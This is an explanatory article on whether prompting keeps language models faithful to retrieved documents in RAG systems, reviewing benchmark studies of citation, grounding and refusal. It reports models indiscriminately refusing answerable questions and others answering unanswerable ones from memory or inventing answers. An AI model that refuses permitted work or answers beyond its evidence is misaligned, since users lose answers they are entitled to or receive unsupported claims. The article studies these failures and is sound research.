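# Why Prompting Often Fails to Keep Language Models Faithful to Retrieved Documents

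## What does it mean for a model to stay faithful to retrieved documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A RAG system searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and places them in the model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. An answer is faithful to the documents, or grounded in them, when they support every claim in it, whether or not the documents are true. Companies use RAG for legal research, customer support and searching their own files, and often want answers based only on the retrieved documents.

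### How a RAG system works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their collection was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A component called the retriever converted the question and each passage into a list of numbers and picked the passages whose lists best matched the question's. Another component, the generator, was a language model with 400 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It took the question and a passage together as input and assigned a probability to each possible answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was a weighted average over the retrieved passages *z*:

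p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. That probability also depends on the generator's weights, so what the generator learned in training can still shape the answer. A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights without a document.

Lewis and colleagues saw their system draw on both retrieved text and its own memory within a single sentence. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved passage strongly influenced the word "Sun" but had very little influence on the words after it. The generator could finish the title from memory, and did so when the researchers gave it only the opening words and no passage.

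*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a simpler arrangement, in which an off-the-shelf search system fetches text from Wikipedia and the researchers add it to the question. Lewis and colleagues had trained their generator on questions with retrieved passages attached, but here the model isn't trained for the task, so the prompt alone has to convey what the documents are for.

Google's developer documentation page *Add contextual information* gives an example in which the developer does the search step by hand. A user asks how to fix a Wi-Fi router whose yellow light is blinking slowly, and the model gives generic troubleshooting advice. The developer then pastes the router's troubleshooting guide into the prompt with the instruction "Respond with only the text provided."

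One reason to build such a system is that parametric memory goes out of date. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-4.1* lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024 for a model released in April 2025, and the model's memory doesn't cover events after the cutoff. Augenstein (2025) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that retraining is expensive. Anyone who runs a RAG system can instead replace a document in minutes. Another reason is that the answer may be in a private contract or staff handbook that was never in the training data. Documents also let people check an answer, since a reader can open a cited page but can't look up where a weight came from. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to update and audit the material as the advantages of keeping it outside the weights.

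Some vendors have promised much more. In 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in one of the company's legal research tools "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested tools from Thomson Reuters and its competitor LexisNexis on more than 200 legal questions. Each tool made a false statement, or cited a source that did not support its claim, between 17% and 33% of the time. Poor retrieval caused some of these errors, so the figures measure whole products, not just how the language model used the documents it received.

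### Faithfulness and correctness

Magesh and colleagues explain RAG with the question of when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against racial segregation in public schools. The answer is 1954. If a retrieved document gave the wrong year, a model that repeated it would be faithful to the document, but its answer would be false.

| The answer is | The retrieved document | The model's answer |
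|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | gives the year as 1954 | 1954 |
| Faithful and false | has a misprint and gives 1945 | 1945 |
| Unfaithful and true | describes the ruling but gives no year | 1954 |
| Unfaithful and false | describes the ruling but gives no year | 1952 |

An answer can be true and still be unfaithful to the document. If the document does not contain the year 1954, the model took it from its parametric memory, the source the developer was trying to exclude. A user who checks the year in an encyclopedia will find it correct, and so will a test that compares answers with an answer key. The model's memory is probably right about a famous case, but it may give the wrong year for an obscure one in the same confident tone, and the reader can't tell the difference from the wording.

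Lewis and colleagues counted it among the advantages of their design that the system could give the right answer even when no retrieved passage contained it, which it did in 11.8% of such cases on one set of questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found much higher rates in newer models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were right 35–62% of the time when the documents did not hold enough information. The researchers attribute most of these correct answers to memory, but some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer with no documents. Guessing can account for some of these, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the documents supplied part of the answer and memory the rest. One question asked who originally voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari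 in Letterland*. The documents named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model had to supply the link between the game and the character.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) shows how memory can therefore inflate a test score. If a reference answer has four claims and the documents contain two of them, a model that uses only the documents can score at most 50%, while a model that adds facts from memory can reach 100%. The test then rewards the use of memory, which the instruction forbids. Song and colleagues correct for this by counting only the claims that the documents contain.

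Faithfulness alone is not enough. A model that declines every question makes no unsupported claims, but it would not be useful. *Orbit AI* (2026), which evaluates a question-answering system for businesses, similarly notes that a response reporting missing evidence can be faithful but incorrect if the evidence was there.

Papers define these terms differently. Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if it rests on law that applies, so an accurate report of an irrelevant case would fail their test. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use a stricter sense of "faithful", in which the document must also have caused the answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and cite a page that agrees, but it may have produced the answer from memory and attached the citation afterwards. They found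 that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this kind. Most studies measure only whether the document supports the answer, which a reader can check by comparing the two. Testing whether the document caused the answer requires an experiment on the model.

### Agreement, contradiction and missing answers

The documents in a prompt can agree with the model's parametric memory, contradict it, or lack the answer. The right response depends on what the user asked for, and is simplest to judge when the user asked for an answer from the documents alone.

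If the documents agree with the model's memory, the model should answer. This case reveals little about faithfulness, because the model will write 1954 whether it used the documents or ignored them.

If the documents contradict the model's memory, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the model should give the documents' answer. For the misprinted page, that answer is 1945. The user may be checking what a file contains, or the document may be right and the memory out of date, as with a refund policy that changed last month. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as a prompt stating that crabs are fictional. Researchers have studied these conflicts mostly with documents they altered on purpose. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in text that a real search returns, so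 a failure rate from altered documents does not directly apply to everyday use.

If the documents lack the answer, the model should decline. In Song and colleagues' example of a refusal, the model apologizes for not finding an answer in the search results. They call a question answerable when the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Joren and colleagues instead ask whether the documents allow a plausible answer, even a false one, which can be judged without a reference answer. In their examples, a passage that mentions that Bob's mother was born in New York does not reveal where Bob was born. If the documents add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the question becomes answerable, even though no sentence states the answer.

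Whether that last step counts as faithful depends on how strict the user wants the model to be. One sample prompt in Google's guide tells the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text but add nothing from outside it. Another forbids inference and tells the model to report facts exactly as they appear. Giving Bob's birthplace would follow the first prompt but violate the second.

Many applications need a model to combine the documents with its memory. Song and colleagues say so in a footnote, and restrict their study to cases where every claim should come from the documents. Joren and colleagues' ideal model answers correctly when the documents and its memory together are enough, and abstains otherwise. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, study both demands by giving models the same questions and documents under different instructions. The "strict" instruction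 is to answer according to the document. The "truth" instruction is to give the factually correct answer, with a warning that the document may be misleading. With the misprinted page about *Brown*, the right response is 1945 under the strict instruction and 1954 under the truth instruction. A test of faithfulness therefore means little unless its prompt makes clear whether the model should follow the document or give the factually correct answer.

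### Instructions, demonstrations and training

A developer can ask for document-only answers in the prompt, either by describing the behaviour or by showing examples of it.

A grounding instruction tells the model to answer only from the supplied documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* suggests wording that restricts the model to "the documents in the provided External Context" when it answers a user. If those documents don't contain the answer, the prompt tells the model to reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists. A grounding instruction that includes a fixed reply like this is a refusal prompt. The guide also has a version that lets the model add basic knowledge of its own where it is confident. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends a similar restriction, along with explicit permission to say "I don't know". For long documents,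 it suggests having the model copy out relevant quotations before it starts the task.

A demonstration is a worked example made up of a question, its documents and a sample answer. For the court system imagined above, one demonstration might pair the question of when the Supreme Court decided *Plessy v. Ferguson* with a passage dating the ruling to 18 May 1896 and the answer "1896, according to document 1". Another might pair a similar question with a passage that has no date and the answer "The documents do not give the year." In their tests, Song and colleagues put two demonstrations before each question. Each demonstration had five documents and an answer with citations. Steering a model with demonstrations is called in-context learning or few-shot prompting.

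*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave people reason to expect a lot from demonstrations. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with only an instruction and 71.2% with several demonstrations, in both cases without any documents. That result measures how well a model recalls facts, rather than how well it uses a document in place of its recall. The paper also leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

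Instructions and demonstrations influence a model only while they are in the prompt, because they leave its weights unchanged. Training changes the weights. In fine-tuning, the most familiar form of training for adapting an existing model, a developer typically collects thousands of examples of the wanted behaviour, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and adjusts the weights until the model reproduces it. The model can then show that behaviour without a reminder in the prompt. Prompting is much cheaper, and developers can do it without access to the weights.

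Sources disagree about whether a developer can rely on the prompt to keep a model faithful to its documents. Song and colleagues tested 2024 models using their own measure, Trust-Score, and concluded that prompting does not achieve this. OpenAI, however, told developers in April 2025 that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct GPT-4.1's behaviour.

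## What happened when models were prompted to cite their documents or refuse?

Song and colleagues published the most direct test of whether prompting keeps models faithful to retrieved documents in September 2024. They gave language models questions with retrieved documents, asked for answers with citations, and compared a plain grounding instruction with a refusal prompt. Under the refusal prompt, some small models went from answering nearly every question to answering almost none. GPT-4 still answered most questions, including hundreds whose documents seemed to lack the answer. The researchers concluded that none of the prompting they tried, including in-context learning, made a model suitable for RAG.

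The conclusion is about models in use in 2024. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are closed models, which outsiders can use but can't download. The others were open models, whose weights anyone can download, and were much smaller, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Their names include their size, so Meta's LLaMA-2-7b has 7 billion. Song and colleagues presented the work as a talk at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

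### The questions and the two prompts

The questions and most of the procedure come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They assembled three sets of questions:

- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions. A full answer to "When did the US break away from England?" gives both the declaration of independence in 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in 1783.
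- QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films that have Gong Li in the cast.
- ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its questions need an explanation, for example of how student loans affect getting a mortgage.

For each question, a search system gave the model the five best passages it found, each about 100 words long. They came from Wikipedia or, for ELI5, from a large collection of web pages. Gao and colleagues had already found that 2023 models had trouble citing passages. On ELI5, the passages that GPT-4 and ChatGPT cited failed to support the whole answer about half the time. Song and colleagues added a score for refusals, which Gao and colleagues had not included.

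Song and colleagues' default prompt is already a grounding instruction, since it instructs the model to write an accurate and concise answer "using only the provided search results", with one to three citations for each statement. The refusal prompt adds that the model should reply with a fixed apology and no explanation if none of the documents contains the answer. Comparing the two prompts shows the effect of this added rule, but not the effect of the words "using only", because both prompts contain them.

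According to the paper's appendix, two demonstrations came before each question, and both were answers with citations. The appendix mentions no demonstration of a refusal, so a model given the refusal prompt apparently received a rule about declining along with two examples of answering.

A program could count refusals under the refusal prompt by searching for the apology, but models declined in their own words under the default prompt. When asked who killed the man in the film *Thelma and Louise*, one model wrote several sentences about the ending and then said the search results gave no clear answer. A person would call that a refusal, but the text search missed it, so the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers to the default prompt.

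### How Trust-Score works

Trust-Score is the average of three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

Trust-Score = ⅓ (F1 for grounded refusals + F1 for answer correctness + F1 for citations)

An F1 score combines two percentages, precision *P* and recall *R*, as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). It is low whenever either is low.

The grounded-refusal score measures whether the model answers the answerable questions and declines the others. It averages two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing. For answering, precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and recall is the share of answerable questions the model answered. For refusing, precision is the share of refused questions that were unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions the model refused.

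ASQA has 948 questions, of which 610 are answerable and 338 are unanswerable. A model that answers all of them has a precision for answering of 610/948, or 64.35%, and a recall of 100%, so its F1 for answering is 78.31. Its F1 for refusing is 0 because it never refuses, and the average of the two F1 scores is 39.15. A model that refuses every question has a precision for refusing of 338/948, or 35.65%, and a recall of 100%. Its F1 is 52.57 for refusing and 0 for answering, for an average of 26.28.

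The ranking reverses on the other two sets, QAMPARI and ELI5, where only 295 and 207 of 1,000 questions, respectively, are answerable. Refusing every question scores 41.35 on QAMPARI and 44.23 on ELI5, while answering every question scores 22.78 and 17.15. Tossing a coin to decide whether to answer each question would score about 49 on ASQA, 48 on QAMPARI and 45 on ELI5, so a model that leans heavily towards one response can do worse than chance.

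The answer-correctness score counts only the claims that the documents contain. For each question it uses the fraction

|G ∩ D ∩ R| / |G ∩ D|

where G is the set of claims in the reference answer, D the claims found in the documents and R the claims in the model's response. If the passages contain both 1776 and 1783 and the model gives only 1776, it gets half a mark. If they contain only 1776, that date alone earns the full mark, and adding 1783 from memory earns nothing. The researchers add up these fractions for the answerable questions that the model answered. Dividing the sum by the number of questions it answered gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives the recall. An extra claim that is false or unsupported costs nothing in this part of the score, although it can lower the citation score.

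Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited documents support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant only if its document doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited documents are enough without it. Both scores come from TRUE, a language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues found that its labels matched people's 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

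The citation score counts only answered questions, so a model can score highly while answering very few. Under the refusal prompt, LLaMA-3-8b answered 14 of the 948 ASQA questions, yet its citation score was 86.50, higher than GPT-4's 84.35. That score accounted for nearly three quarters of LLaMA-3-8b's total Trust-Score of 39.36.

### What the refusal prompt changed

The table gives Song and colleagues' results for the models they tested with both prompts. Each cell shows the result with the default prompt on the left and with the refusal prompt on the right.

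| Model | ASQA questions answered | Trust-Score, ASQA | Trust-Score, QAMPARI | Trust-Score, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 94.3% → 0% | 47.85 → 8.76 | 14.42 → 13.78 | 19.65 → 15.57 |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 97.6% → 17.4% | 34.19 → 25.58 | 8.73 → 20.00 | 14.93 → 26.50 |
| LLaMA-3-8b | 89.7% → 1.5% | 58.50 → 39.36 | 20.38 → 24.92 | 29.28 → 14.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.4% → 71.2% | 61.85 → 67.64 | 23.69 → 38.95 | 31.61 → 49.31 |
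| GPT-4 | 92.7% → 86.8% | 65.41 → 69.72 | 32.08 → 40.35 | 38.15 → 49.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% → 84.6% | 59.86 → 64.36 | 19.13 → 39.78 | 26.27 → 25.92 |

LLaMA-2-7b shows the all-or-nothing pattern most clearly. It answered 94.3% of the ASQA questions under the default prompt and none under the refusal prompt, although the passages were the same and 64% of the questions were answerable. The share it answered fell from 93.6% to zero on QAMPARI and from 95.3% to 0.5% on ELI5. The researchers call this indiscriminate refusal and say the models had become too sensitive to the prompt.

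They add that the refusal prompt tends to help more capable models, such as LLaMA-2-13b and LLaMA-3-8b. Their own figures only partly support this. Both models did worse on ASQA with the refusal prompt, and LLaMA-3-8b's score on ELI5 fell by half. LLaMA-3-8b did improve on QAMPARI, but the share of questions it answered there dropped from 70.8% to 3.9%, and its grounded-refusal score fell slightly. Almost all of the gain came from better citations in the 39 answers it still gave.

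The closed models behaved differently. The refusal prompt raised GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's scores on all three sets, and Claude's on two. Claude's large gain on QAMPARI is hard to interpret because, under the default prompt, it answered 69.9% of the questions but scored exactly 0 for both correctness and citations. A strong model is unlikely to get all of those answers wrong, so the scoring program probably couldn't process their format. The refusal prompt barely changed how many of the questions Claude answered.

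Counts calculated from the published percentages show that, on QAMPARI, GPT-4 refused 123 of the 705 unanswerable questions under the default prompt and 263 under the refusal prompt. With the refusal prompt, it wrongly refused only 3 of the 295 answerable questions, so almost all of its refusals were correct. But it also answered 442 questions that it should have declined. Overall, it answered 73.4% of the questions, although only 29.5% were answerable.

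On ASQA, the added rule led GPT-4 to decline 41 more unanswerable questions, but also 15 more answerable ones. It still declined only 98 of the 338 unanswerable questions. The tradeoff was better on ELI5, where GPT-4 declined 362 of the 793 unanswerable questions, up from 168, and answered 184 of the 207 answerable ones, down only slightly from 203.

The refusal prompt often replaced one bad policy with another in the small LLaMA models. It moved GPT-4 in the intended direction every time, but GPT-4 still answered most of the unanswerable questions on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. A support desk using GPT-4 in 2024 would have benefited from adding the prompt but would still have needed another check on the answers. Trust-Align, Song and colleagues' training method, brought LLaMA-3-8b to 69.23 on ASQA, about level with GPT-4 under the refusal prompt. Later models still performed poorly at refusal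 in some tests, including *RefusalBench* by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, where accuracy fell below 50% on tasks with several documents.

Size alone doesn't explain which models collapse. Under the refusal prompt, Qwen-2.5-1.5b, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 98.5% of the ASQA questions. The 3-billion-weight version answered 27.4%, and the 7-billion version 92.1%. In Meta's LLaMA-3.2 family, the 1-billion version answered 60.2% and the 3-billion version 1.3%. Qwen-2.5-7b had a higher Trust-Score than GPT-4 on QAMPARI, at 43.96 against 40.35, partly because it declined more questions. Song and colleagues report no default-prompt results for these families, so it isn't clear how much of this behaviour the refusal rule caused. The results do show that models of similar size can answer very different shares of questions under the same prompt.

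Their conclusion about "various prompting methods" also covers a procedure in which the model answers from memory, without documents. A program then searches the five passages for one that fits each sentence and attaches it as a citation. Gao and colleagues had tried this with ChatGPT on ASQA, letting the program choose from 100 passages. The cited passages supported 26.7% of the model's sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model was given five passages before answering. The poor citations are a reason to avoid this procedure, but they don't show whether a model obeys a grounding instruction, because the model had no documents to follow when it answered.

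### How much came from memory

Song and colleagues write that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rely heavily on parametric memory even when they have documents. Their main evidence is a measure they call S_param. It uses questions whose documents contain none of the claims in the reference answer, and looks for correct claims in the model's response that the documents can't have supplied:

S_param = (1/N) Σ |(R − D) ∩ G| / |R|

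N is the number of questions the model answered, and the other letters mean the same as before. If the passages name no Gong Li films and the model lists four titles, one of them correct, that answer contributes 25%.

Under the refusal prompt, GPT-4 scored 12.71% on ASQA, 13.05% on QAMPARI and 9.05% on ELI5. GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower on each. Claude was close to GPT-4 on ASQA and QAMPARI but scored only 1.76% on ELI5. Song and colleagues observe that models that answer more questions tend to score higher. LLaMA-2-7b scored 0 on ASQA and QAMPARI because it answered no questions. LLaMA-3-8b was an exception, with the highest score on QAMPARI, 16.92%, while answering only 39 questions.

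S_param misses much of a model's use of memory. In the Gong Li example, the three wrong titles probably came from memory too, but S_param counts only the correct one. It also excludes questions whose documents contain the answer, even though a model may answer those from memory without using the passage. Song and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and suggest that GPT-4's high correctness and somewhat weaker citations on ASQA are a sign of it. The argument is weak, because a model that read the right passage and cited the wrong one would get the same scores. A figure of 13% is best treated as a minimum, and it isn't enough by itself to establish that a model relies heavily on memory.

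Other evidence suggests that models are likely to fall back on memory for these questions. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT no documents, its correctness on ASQA was 38.3%, only slightly below the 40.4% it reached with five passages. On QAMPARI and ELI5, it did better without passages. They inspected the answers and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. They scored correctness against the full reference answer, so a model could get credit for facts that no passage contained. A model with this much relevant knowledge has an answer available whenever the search fails, and the instruction has to prevent the model from using it.

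Song and colleagues also tried to trace where wrong answers came from. They used QAMPARI because its answers are lists, which divide easily into separate items. For answerable questions, they checked whether each wrong item a model gave appeared anywhere in the documents. They attributed items that didn't appear to the model's memory. The source of the others was uncertain, since the model could have remembered them or picked them out of a passage by mistake.

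| Model | Wrong items found in the documents | Wrong items not in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8b | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 10.7% |

The researchers emphasise that their trained models had fewer items from memory, at 4% to 7%. But for every prompted model in the table, at least 72% of the wrong items were in the documents. A model that lists a film from a passage about another actress has used its documents but misread them, so telling it again to use only the documents would not address that error. The analysis covers only answerable questions, which excludes the 442 QAMPARI questions that GPT-4 should have declined, where memory might play a larger part.

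### The answerability labels and the demonstrations

All the refusal figures depend on labels that a program assigned. The researchers first searched the documents for the exact text of a reference answer, then used TRUE to check whether the document supported it. In one of their examples, the reference answer for the number of state parks in Virginia is 38, and a retrieved passage mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail. The text search finds a match, but TRUE correctly rejects it.

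Song and colleagues repeated part of the study using only the text search to label questions. The number of answerable questions rose from 610 to 779 on ASQA and from 295 to 586 on QAMPARI, so adding the TRUE check changes the label of almost three in ten QAMPARI questions. Some of the extra matches are surely accidents like the 38 miles. But both methods start with an exact match, so both miss passages that give the answer in different words.

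LLaMA-2-7b answered no ASQA or QAMPARI questions under the refusal prompt, so its failure doesn't depend on which questions were labeled answerable. The labels do affect how much GPT-4 appears to over-answer. It answered 73.4% of QAMPARI questions, which is 44 percentage points above the share of answerable questions under the stricter labels and 15 points above it under the looser ones.

ELI5 is also difficult to assess because an open question can have many good answers. The test reduces each reference answer to three claims and counts a question as unanswerable if the documents support none of them. Gao and colleagues warn that such claims may not cover every possible answer. Song and colleagues' training data includes a similar case, a question about why burns blister. The reference answer explained that blisters protect the skin underneath, but the extracted claims left this out. Judged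 by those claims, a passage that explained only how blisters protect the skin would not count as containing an answer.

GPT-4's citations suggest that this matters. Under the refusal prompt, it answered 615 ELI5 questions, only about 30% of which were labelled answerable. Yet the documents it cited supported an average of 61.3% of the sentences in each answer. Even if every sentence in the answers to answerable questions was supported, the answers to the "unanswerable" ones would still have to average about 45% support to produce that figure. The same calculation for ASQA gives at least 51%. A supported sentence may not help answer the question, so these were not necessarily good answers. But as measured by TRUE, the passages GPT-4 cited supported much of what it wrote when, according to the labels, it should have declined.

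The other limitation is the number and kind of demonstrations. Gao and colleagues had found that including at least one demonstration improved results, but the prompt could hold only a few because each contains five passages, and ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. GPT-4 could take in twice as many, even in 2023. Song and colleagues report no in-context learning results with a different number of demonstrations, or with none, so their figures don't show what the demonstrations contributed.

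They also don't report testing a pair of demonstrations in which one has passages that contain the answer and the other has similar passages that lack it, followed by the apology. That pair would show the model when to decline, which the refusal prompt only describes. LLaMA-2-7b refused everything even though, by the appendix's description, both of its demonstrations contained answers, so it evidently wasn't just copying them. The experiment doesn't show whether a contrasting pair would have made its refusals more selective.

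## Do newer models notice when the documents lack the answer?

By 2025, leading models usually recognised when a single passage didn't contain the answer, at least if the prompt told them to check. They were much less reliable when the passage contained something close to the answer, when there were ten passages, or when they did the searching themselves. A test of 27 models in October 2026 found no clear link between a model's release date and how often it admitted that it lacked an answer.

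Obeying "use only the document" is fairly easy when the document has the answer, because the model only has to find and repeat it. Declining is harder because the model must judge that the evidence is missing, ambiguous or defective before it can apply the rule. No particular word in a passage marks a gap, and search systems return text on the right topic, so an inadequate passage usually looks helpful.

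### Failing to notice and answering anyway

Suppose a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, and the retrieved passage gives only the date of the case's second hearing, December 1953. A model that answers "1953" has mistaken the hearing date for the decision date and failed to notice that the answer is missing. Another model answers "1954" but, when asked whether the passage dates the decision, correctly replies that it does not. This second model could tell that the passage lacked the answer, but it answered anyway.

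Researchers often can't tell from the answer alone which failure occurred, because a model could also write 1954 without checking the passage. They therefore have to ask both questions.

Joren and colleagues came close to doing this in 2024. They counted documents as sufficient if the documents allow a plausible answer, which rules out incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

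The researchers labelled 115 difficult cases by hand for whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro do the same. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. The researchers also had several models answer what appear to be the same questions. In the 52 cases where the documents were insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 21 wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 19 and GPT-4o gave 8.

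Even if all of Gemini's mistakes as a judge fell on those 21 questions, it could identify the gap in at least 13 of them when asked directly. This is good evidence that Gemini had the ability to spot the gap but didn't reliably use it while answering. However, the judging prompt made the task easier by telling the model to split the question into smaller ones and work through them before deciding.

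### Passages with a deliberate defect

Documents can have problems other than a missing answer. Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench, released in October 2025, by taking answerable questions and adding one defect at a time. They started with 200 questions that leading models had answered correctly. Of these, 100 had one Wikipedia passage each, and the other 100 had ten passages each, of which at most five were relevant. Language models then rewrote the question or the passages, following a catalogue of 176 instructions that covered six kinds of defect.

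| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for "the bat's weight", and the passage mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
| Contradiction | One sentence gives revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the CEO is, and the passage describes only the company's products |
| False premise | The question asks why the company's Mars division failed, but it has no such division |
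| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passage gives the pay of two of fifty employees |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks whether a company is a good investment, and the passage gives only its share price |

Each defect came in three intensities. The model should still answer when the defect is slight (low intensity) but decline at medium and high intensity. Four models wrote the altered versions, and the researchers kept a version only if all four approved it. This left 1,600 cases with a single passage and 1,506 with ten passages. A human expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the ten-passage cases.

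The refusal prompt was about as explicit as it could be. It banned outside knowledge, defined a refusal code with an example for each defect, and ranked the codes in case several applied.

On single passages, GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused 62.8% of those it should have answered. o4-mini refused 17.8% of the answerable questions and answered 21.5% of the unanswerable ones. The Claude models fell between them, refusing 32–42% of the answerable questions and answering about 11% of the unanswerable ones. These refusal rates overstate how cautious the models would be in everyday use, because every "answerable" question in the test had been altered to contain a slight defect. GPT-4o had answered the unaltered versions correctly.

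With ten passages, the models differed more. Amazon's Nova-Premier answered 53.7% of the unanswerable questions. It attempted 357 of the answerable ones, while GPT-4o attempted 49.

The best-known result is that refusal accuracy fell below 50% with several documents, but a refusal counts as accurate only if the model also gives the right code. The best model on single passages, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 73.0%, and the best with ten passages, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. GPT-4o scored 39.9% with ten passages, but another 38.0% of all its responses were refusals with the wrong code. Someone who only wants the system not to make up an answer would count many of those as successes.

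Models did best when the information was absent. On single passages, they gave the right code in 76–98% of these cases, although this partly reflects their tendency to use "missing information" as a catch-all. When the defect was the wrong level of detail, the best score was 31.1%. The prompt spelled out the rule, so the frequent wrong codes suggest that models often failed to understand the defect. But models that answered were never separately asked whether they saw a problem, so the test can't show how often they saw one and answered anyway.

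### Size, reasoning and repeated searching

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor longer reasoning helps, but their evidence on size is mixed. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% as the OLMo-2 models grew from 1 to 32 billion weights, and it roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. Only the Qwen 1.5 family's accuracy stayed low at every size. The evidence on reasoning comes from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, whose accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when it could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning first. They didn't compare different refusal prompts, so their results don't show whether other wording would have helped.

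In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models using a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, frozen as of 31 March 2025. The frozen copy contains answers to 700 of the questions, while 300 concern later additions to the game. The models could also use their memory, so the test does not measure document-only answering.

One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Google's Gemma 4 31B pointed this out and declined to answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. It apparently noticed the omission but treated it as proof that the item doesn't exist. That answer is false, and in a document-only system it would also be unfaithful, since no passage supports it.

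Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly more likely to decline when they lacked an answer. The result for newer models changes if a denial like Qwen's also counts as declining.

Compared with no documents, a single search that retrieved five passages made models more likely to admit they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting models request up to two more rounds of searching reversed part of this gain in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also made these admissions less common. Extra passages on the right topic probably give a model more material for a plausible answer, even when none of them contains the correct one.

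In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models more freedom to search, allowing them up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each of the 889 questions takes two to five steps, and one step is impossible to complete because it assumes something false, asks for something unknown or omits a necessary detail. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Declined for the right reason | Answered as if the question were valid | Used up its searches without replying |
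|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

Nine of the ten models correctly declined less often with search than without it. All did worst on questions that omitted a detail, where the top score was 11.6%. However, the researchers gave no instruction to decline and switched off the models' reasoning modes. The results show what these models do by default, and a refusal prompt might have improved their scores.

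Xie and colleagues argue that models' main difficulty is declining to answer. When a model did decline, it named the right flaw 84.7–98.4% of the time. But a model that declines has presumably noticed something wrong, so this is little evidence of what it noticed when it answered.

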